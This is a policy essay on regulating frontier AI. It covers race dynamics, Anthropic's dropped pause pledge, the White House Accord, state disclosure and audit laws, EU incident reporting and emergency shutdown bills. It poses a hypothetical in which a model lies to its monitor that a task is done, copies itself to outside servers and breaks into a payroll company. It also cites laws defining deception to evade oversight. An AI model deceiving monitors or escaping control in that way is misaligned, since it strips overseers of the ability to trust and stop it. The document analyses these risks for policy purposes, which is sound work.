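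Safety cases have also failed in industries that understand their machines far better. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the job as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues that asking people to prove a system is safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. A regulator could follow her advice by paying a second team to look for flaws in each case, though many of the people qualified to do so work for the AI companies.

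The effect of a safety-case law depends on what happens when the developer's argument isn't good enough. If the developer may proceed anyway, the law only requires disclosure. If it may not, the law does have a pass mark, and whoever reviews the case sets it. In 2026, no developer can show that its alignment methods would work on a superintelligence, so no honest reviewer could accept a safety case for one. The law would then amount to a ban until a developer could show this. A reviewer who felt obliged to approve something would soon accept arguments like the one for the Nimrod.

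## Competition, company interests and the cost of acting alone

Even a well-drafted rule burdens the companies and countries that obey it, and they may fall behind those that don't. Musk made this point to the governors about companies, and Graham made it to Altman about countries. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but nobody wants to hold back alone.

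### Two developers

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both are careful, each earns 50, with a 2% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both race, each still earns 50 without a disaster, but the chance of one is 20%. If only one races, it earns 90 and the other earns 10, and the chance of disaster is 18%, because one reckless developer is almost as dangerous as two. The table shows each company's expected profit under these invented numbers, with company A's profit listed first.

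| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 49, 49 | 8, 74 |
| **A races** | 74, 8 | 40, 40 |

Both companies would rather have 49 than 40, but each earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so they both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A held back alone, it would give up four-fifths of its profit to lower the risk by two percentage points.

This assumes that the companies care only about profit. But executives would also die in an extinction, so each company might count a disaster as a loss beyond the lost profit. If that extra loss is above about 155, or one and a half times the whole market, A prefers to be careful as long as B is. It has to be above about 1,590 for A to be careful while B races. Between those two values, the companies will either both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

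The dilemma also disappears if the risk is small. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always race do better than two who are always careful, unless constant racing carries more than about a 13% chance of losing everything. Below that level, the players have no reason to want an agreement to be careful.

In a real race, companies can also respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. When the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Purely selfish firms can keep to the safe pace if the yearly risk from racing is at least

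(1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of racing speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own racing raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's racing lowers it. The formula gives the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, which is what a firm gains by speeding up alone, the leader does better to slow down for a while, even if its rival never does. If the risk is between the two values, racing and restraint are both stable.

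If α is 50% a year, β is 30%, and safety research moves at half the racing speed, restraint is possible only when the risk is at least 10% a year, and acting alone pays only when it is above 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied a risk of about 0.13% a year under rapid progress, and Hubinger's estimate comes to about 1%. Those figures are for mass death. A much smaller accident could ruin a company, so the risk that matters to shareholders is higher, but it would have to be far higher than either estimate before profit alone made companies hold back.

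A company can also have good reason to stop when the danger is mainly to itself. OpenAI paused training unilaterally in September 2026 after its agents misbehaved. A company that can't control its agents risks lawsuits and lost customers whatever its rivals do.

Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can't see each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that hides new AI systems before releasing them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Over a middle range of risks, restraint fails if the rival's reaction is delayed too long.

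### Two countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that could build superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the model, a country that pauses to make its system safe may still finish first, and its system causes no catastrophe. A country that races is more likely to finish first, but if it does, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

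The table shows the results of their formulas for a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable countries. Winning safely counts as 1, losing safely as 0, and a catastrophe as a loss to both countries. A country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Best choice |
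|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race regardless |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause regardless |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. The second is a trust dilemma, the term *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses for the race to superintelligence. In a trust dilemma, each country would keep an agreement if it believed the other would. Pausing alone only lowers a country's chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12%, because its rival will probably win the race.

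In this example, a country should pause alone if a catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as winning is good. Most people would say extinction is far worse than that, so leaders who believed the 15% figure would have little reason to race. But if racing carried only a 1% risk and gave the same advantage in speed, a mutual pause would hold only if a catastrophe were at least 38 times as bad as winning is good, and pausing alone would be justified only if it were at least about 170 times as bad. The disagreement about racing is therefore largely about how likely a catastrophe is.

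In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. The table leaves out this effect because it treats the rival's choice as fixed. They also think people overestimate the benefits of winning. Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but their evidence for this is mostly summits and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, before the second Trump administration took office.

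### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause AI training because of its competitors. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became too capable for the safeguards in place.

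Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that once AI can greatly speed up AI research, every frontier developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself plans to test its models' behavior, keep logs of its AI development, and publish reports that outsiders review. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

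Anthropic's main reason is the collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it couldn't tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed one. It supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some safeguards, such as security against the most capable government hackers, may be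 impossible for any company alone.

That last reason has nothing to do with competition. If a safeguard is impossible, a policy that requires it will eventually force the company to stop, which is what a pledge to pause is for. Critics objected that Anthropic had dropped the commitment just as it might start to matter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about whether the company had ever promised to pause regardless of what others did.

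The original policy influenced competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that 11 companies followed and that the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But writing a framework costs a company little, and no competitor was obliged to follow Anthropic into an expensive pause.

Anthropic still promises to follow some of its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. This promise is sensible in a trust dilemma because it gives rivals less reason to race and doesn't bind Anthropic if they do. But Anthropic has no reliable way to know what its rivals are doing.

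### What companies want from government

A company willing to hold back if its rivals do too has an honest reason to ask for a law that would bind them all. Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

A company that wanted to keep out competitors might ask for the same things, because it can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up can't. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. It is therefore hard to judge a company's motive from the request alone, but the details help. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs, and the leading House proposal of June 2026 applied its audits only to companies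 with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A rule with that exemption protects large companies from start-ups much less than critics fear, though it could still burden a growing rival. Some of the people giving the warnings, such as Coxon, who had just left the industry, also have no market to protect.

The suspicion is more convincing when applied to the rules companies resist. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and said that such rules should come from the federal government, which had not passed any. By May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), large technology companies were increasingly lobbying Congress for a single national standard that would override state laws. A company could sincerely want national rules and still be pleased if Congress overrode state laws but never passed national rules to replace them.

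AI companies and their backers disagree about what regulation they would accept, and they have also funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, the month it dropped its pledge, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safeguards.

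### The Trump administration's position

The Trump administration treats regulation mainly as a threat to America's lead in AI. The legislative framework it published in March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 2 June, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order tells agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency designate the most capable as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

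The order adds that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license or other compulsory approval for new AI models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that an official at the National Economic Council pushed for this language. Others wanted the testing to be mandatory, but David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had already left the White House, got them to keep it voluntary. The clause limits only what agencies can do under the order, so Congress could still create a license. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions since April already amount to licensing in practice. Even if that is right, the tests involved cover hacking and not loss of control.

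In September, after Amodei called for slower AI development and other executives agreed, Trump dismissed the idea. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". His question is a better reason to take the warnings seriously than to doubt them, because a company seeking protection from competitors wouldn't ask for a law that would bankrupt it. His view of the risk better explains why he rejected a slowdown, since for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, racing is the best choice whatever rivals do.

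### The White House Accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with Brockman for OpenAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agrees to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, during training as well as deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems
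- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies will also meet to set standards, and they accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The accord goes further than the executive order in some ways. It covers alignment as well as hacking, and it calls for companies to monitor their models throughout training and deployment, while the order provides for at most 30 days of government access. Few company frameworks described any outside check on safeguards, so a company that keeps its promise to work with an auditor may have to change its practices.

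But the accord doesn't define a "robust" control or specify how well a model must behave, and it lets each company choose its own auditor. It also doesn't require anyone to stop training if an audit goes badly. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it isn't legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The heads of Microsoft and other technology companies attended the meeting without signing. Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't say who would be on it or what it could do.

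Under the accord, several rivals promised the same thing at once, but each company's audit goes to its own board. This doesn't solve the collective-action problem, because a company will hold back only if it can tell that its competitors are doing so.

### Preemption

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, has become one of the main obstacles to a national AI safety law. Congress has not passed one, so the binding American rules for frontier developers come from states such as California. A national bill could strengthen those rules or eliminate them.

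Congress has already refused to override state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that an attempt to override state laws through a defense bill also failed. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. Politicians in both parties objected. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as saying that "an executive order can't block states".

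In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors examine their records every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The audits would have expired along with the ban on state regulation.

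Labor unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours. An AI safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Outside audits are among the most popular ideas in AI safety, but including them wasn't enough to pass the bill, because many of its opponents had other concerns. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers describe their training data, and an audit for catastrophic risk doesn't tell people whether a company used their work. State legislators could reasonably prefer no federal law to a weak one that replaced their own. Companies have little reason to accept federal audits if they still have to obey every state's laws. Dropping preemption would lose the support of industry and its allies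 in Congress, while keeping it would lose many of the people who wanted stronger rules. As a result, Congress may be unable to pass any bill that contains audits even if a majority supports them.

The sponsors have since narrowed the proposal. Their Frontier Act, introduced in July, would stop states from adding new obligations for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Trahan went further in November and called for "floor preemption", which would let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one.

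That would answer the states' main objection but give companies much less of what they want, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's law as well as the federal one. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective. If federal law required a confidential audit every six months and a state required a public one every year, a court could plausibly rule either way.

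## Disclosure, audits and government expertise

The state laws at stake in the fight over preemption mainly require companies to disclose information. A legislature that doesn't know how to make AI safe can still order companies to publish their plans, report accidents and let outsiders check their work. It can use what it learns to write a stricter rule later.

California took this route after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He convened a group of experts, and SB 53 put their recommendations into law in September 2025. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch". Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of any model. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, says that the California and New York laws are starting to work as a national standard.

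### What the laws require

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must address, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight while its own staff are using it. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, which covers models that a rule about releases would miss.

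The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

| Law | Who is covered | What they disclose or report | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
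|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, model reports, internal risk summaries, incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the company; incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
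| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Much the same; incidents within 72 hours | Independent auditor, state emergency agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

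The American penalties are small. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, while 3% of its revenue would be $600 million. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but cut them to bring the law closer to California's. The fines in all three states apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions from investors and no revenue must report an incident if its model is big enough, but these laws set no fine for failing to report.

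New York's most useful addition may be its new office. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers pay its running costs, so the state can hire specialists without relying entirely on its own budget. Companies must also file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement is a registration rather than a license, but it does let officials know whom to contact.

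Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. These audits are compulsory, unlike the ones companies promised in the White House Accord. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement begins in January 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law.

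Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with the people who check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Oversight of this kind would complement private certification, because developers who can choose among certifiers have a reason to choose the most lenient. Winter and Bullock like the idea of private certifiers but say a competent public office would still have to license or supervise them.

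### One incident under two sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a model in California and Europe and also uses it for research. Engineers discover that a copy reported to the monitoring software that its task was finished, then copied itself to rented servers and broke into a payroll company. They shut it down within days. The break-in costs a few million dollars, and nobody is hurt.

SB 53 requires a report only if this was a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

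- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or other unauthorized access to them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

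Only the fourth definition could apply. The false message to the monitor looks like deception, though the company might argue that the risk of catastrophe was no higher than before. If the model had escaped through a badly configured network without deceiving anyone, the company would have had nothing to report, even though it had lost control of the model. The July attack on Hugging Face raises the same problem, since it is not known to have injured anyone. New York's shorter deadline doesn't help, because the state uses the same four definitions.

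If the incident does count, the company has 15 days after discovering it to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The company must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe what happened in "a short and plain statement", and disclose whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to report the incident to the police or another suitable authority. The office must review the reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. SB 53 doesn't let the office inspect the model, demand more documents or order a shutdown. The public can't obtain the report through a records request and will see only anonymized totals once a year. The Attorney General can seek a fine if the company reported late, made a misleading statement or broke its own framework, but not simply because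 the model escaped.

The Code of Practice fits the incident better. It explicitly counts a model copying its own weights to outside computers as a serious cybersecurity breach. The company would have to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the matter. The reports have to cover the chain of events, the probable cause and the company's response. The first report would be due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten for a death.

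Under the AI Act, the AI Office can then demand documents, test the model itself, and ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses can be fined. But an American company might leave the European market instead. The Act may not cover a model the company has never sold there, so it is harder for the EU to stop a dangerous experiment in California than to keep a dangerous product out of Europe.

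### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

It is too early to tell whether these laws have made AI safer. SB 53 took effect less than a year ago, and its first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027. The EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

An early dispute over California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, suggests that enforcement will be difficult. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A court would have to decide what the framework meant.

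Disclosure rules have a longer record in other industries. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade. James Hamilton found that companies' share prices dropped when the first figures came out, and Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut emissions more than their competitors. Some of the fall in reported releases probably came from other laws and from new ways of estimating releases, but embarrassment seems to have helped. But investors could compare factories by pounds released per year, and no similar figure exists for the chance that an AI company loses control of a model.

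Even the success stories of disclosure can be weaker than they first looked. Los Angeles began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and a study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about a fifth. Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined the data in 2019 and attributed the apparent improvement largely to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before grading began.

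The best evidence on audits comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with several hundred factories. For half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

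Illinois has adopted only part of that design. In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the following year. The developer can also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The public and the state get a redacted report, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything. A legislature could fix much of this before alignment is solved by having a state office assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work.

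### Complying with a weak plan

A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it. The law requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten topics, including the use of outside evaluators. A company could arguably satisfy this by writing that it will use outside evaluators when it thinks they would help. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" the same topics. That wording makes a vague answer harder to defend, but the law still sets no minimum level of safety.

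The penalties may even encourage companies to write weaker frameworks. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that fails a test and another promises only to consider the results. If both release a model that fails, only the first has broken its framework. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic's pledge to pause had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company could have legally dropped it on those terms.

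Supporters can reply that even a weak plan is useful once it is published. Journalists and customers can compare it with competitors' plans, employees can report that the company isn't following it, and legislators can see which promises are common enough to require of everyone. SaferAI could score companies' frameworks only because the companies had published them. The ban on misleading statements also makes it risky for a company to exaggerate its precautions.

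This reply works if somebody later uses the information to raise the standard. SaferAI's low scores were public for months without leading to a law that set a minimum, so publication alone isn't enough. Winter and Bullock want auditors to judge whether a company's policies are adequate as well as whether it follows them. The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance, although it also assesses the company's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) rightly calls independent verification a significant step, but an auditor could correctly confirm that a company had followed an inadequate plan.

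The whistleblower protections have a similar limit. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds the models and notices something alarming may not qualify. Other California laws protect anyone who reports a violation of law, but a developer can build a dangerous model without breaking any law. Winter and Bullock recommend a bipartisan federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would protect people who report serious danger even if no one has broken the law.

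### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their overall strategy "radical optionality", meaning that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. The argument has four premises: AI might transform society within ten years, nobody knows what form its risks will take, some government oversight will eventually be unavoidable, and building the ability to provide it takes years. A government that starts hiring only when the danger is obvious will therefore be too late.

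Winter and Bullock's program includes disclosure and audits, better protection against theft, and definitions that an agency can update without a new law. They also want a law establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, and more money for it. Britain spends roughly ten times as much on its equivalent. They think detailed confidential reports should go to the federal government, because most states lack the staff to use them or keep them secure. The Biden administration had proposed a rule requiring such reports. Winter and Bullock say it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and that none of the companies objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

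Much of the strategy depends on recruitment, but companies can pay AI specialists many times a government salary. Marsh, like Winter and Bullock, suggests a reserve corps of outside experts whom the government could call on. He also recommends borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits, and putting them in small teams with a wide remit instead of under managers who don't understand AI. He warns against hiring only people who share the administration's politics.

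The "radical" part is the budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation, and say this would be justified even with a 95% chance of wasting the money. The break-even test supports them up to a point. A program costing $1 billion a year works out to about $3 per American. If the risk is about 0.13% a year, the expert panel's rate for rapid progress, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, the program would need to remove only 0.02% of the risk to be worth the money. If it had a 5% chance of working, success would need to remove about half a percent of the risk.

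This argument supports only limited spending. With the same 5% chance of removing a tenth of the risk, preparation would be worth about $65 a person, or $22 billion a year. That is far more than anyone is proposing to spend on federal AI expertise. But a program costing 1% of GDP would not be worth the money, even if it had a 5% chance of removing all the risk.

Winter and Bullock recognize that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them. They respond that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposals let the government gather information rather than give orders. This is a good answer for testing and hiring, but the strategy settles little, because at some point the government would have to give an order.

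### A joint committee on AGI

Marsh proposes that Congress build its own expertise. He argues that the existing science and commerce committees are large and overworked, and that AGI affects the work of every other committee too. His proposed Joint Select Committee on AGI would consist of a few of the best-informed members of both chambers and last two years. It would have specialist staff, handle classified information, and have the power to subpoena the heads of AI companies.

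The subpoenas matter most because, under the state laws, a company largely decides which risks to assess and how to summarize them. A committee could demand the internal forecasts and failed tests behind the summary. It could also question two companies about the same danger and compare their answers. The committee would survive a change of president, whereas an executive agency's priorities might not.

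The committee could understand the problem and still lack the votes to act on it. Most joint committees can't send bills to the floor, so the members would have to persuade the same committees that Marsh considers overworked. In 1946 Congress gave one joint committee, on atomic energy, much more power, including the power to write legislation. That committee developed expertise, but critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it supervised, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Marsh's two-year limit reduces that danger, but it also means the staff might leave just as they became useful.

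### Whether there would be time to act

Radical optionality assumes that a government which has prepared will see clear evidence of danger while it can still do something. The cost of being wrong about this depends on how likely the danger is. Let r be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, K the loss from the catastrophe, h the cost of halting AI development, and q the chance that a clear warning arrives in time. Assume that a halt always works and that there are no false alarms. Halting now costs h. Waiting for the warning has an expected cost of

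r × (q × h + (1 − q) × K)

so waiting is better if

q > (rK − h) / (r(K − h))

The table uses invented values of 100 for the catastrophe and 10 for the halt.

| Chance of catastrophe without intervention | Chance of a timely warning needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | None |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 89% |

Someone who puts the danger of an AI catastrophe at 5% can support radical optionality even if they don't expect a warning, but someone who puts it at 50% needs to be almost sure that a warning will come. The case for waiting is stronger if a halt would be more expensive or might not work.

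Governments have been slow so far. SB 53 took almost a year from introduction to taking effect, even though it was a mild bill that built on an earlier one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a developer of general-purpose models until more than five years later. Preparation would shorten these delays, since an agency that already has staff and legal authority can act without waiting for a legislature.

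A shortage of expertise is only one cause of delay. Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress still disagreed about what a law should do. Better-informed members might have agreed sooner, but some of them disagreed about preemption and China, and more knowledge of AI would not have settled that.

Winter and Bullock's own examples also count against the premise. They point out that experts in early 2020 thought COVID-19 was less of a problem than the flu, and that the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by about 25% a year. They use these cases to argue for preparing early, but the cases also suggest that officials with both data and expertise can misread rapid growth. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, officials might have only weeks of useful warning.

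*Mapping AI Policy* classes incident reports as a response to harm, an approach that lets society learn from mistakes but is less suitable when the harm can't be reversed. The reports would give good warning if small failures came before large ones, as they often do in aviation, but much less if a capable system behaved well until it had a real chance of escaping control.

Winter and Bullock suggest saving time by passing rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, Congress could decide now that if a model copies itself to outside computers without permission, its developer must stop using it until officials have investigated. Legislators who doubt the danger lose little by voting for a rule they expect never to apply. But people must be able to recognize the triggering event, and Anthropic had trouble telling whether its own models had crossed its thresholds for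 biological risk. An escape is easier to recognize than a dangerous ability, but a rule triggered by an escape would take effect only after the model had gotten out.

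## Emergency powers, liability and protection against damage

Congress can act on the risk of an AI catastrophe without choosing a remedy in advance or knowing how to align a superintelligence. It can let an official stop a model that proves dangerous, make developers pay for the harm their systems do, or strengthen the laboratories and computer networks that an AI system might attack.

### The order against Anthropic

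The US government has already stopped two frontier models with export controls, a law meant for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or let any foreign person use them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and notes that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, according to Fortune (2026). The government didn't publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) relies on the company's account of it.

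Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thinks the episode shows the need for a proper emergency power. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that set no risk thresholds and offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Export controls are a poor fit because they govern who may use a model, so a company with an all-American staff could presumably go on training and running a dangerous one. But the order also shows that a government can take a model off the market in an evening if it wants to.

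### Two bills that would create an emergency power

Six weeks later, on 23 July, House members introduced two bills that would give officials such a power. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the broader one. It would also provide for audits, limit state law and create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, which California's law doesn't do. The under secretary would also license independent organizations to assess the largest developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says these assessors could see a company's unredacted records at any time.

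The assessors would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a standard of sorts, but it restates the break-even test, and the assessors would have no better way of estimating the risk than Congress has.

Lieu wrote the other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it.

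| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
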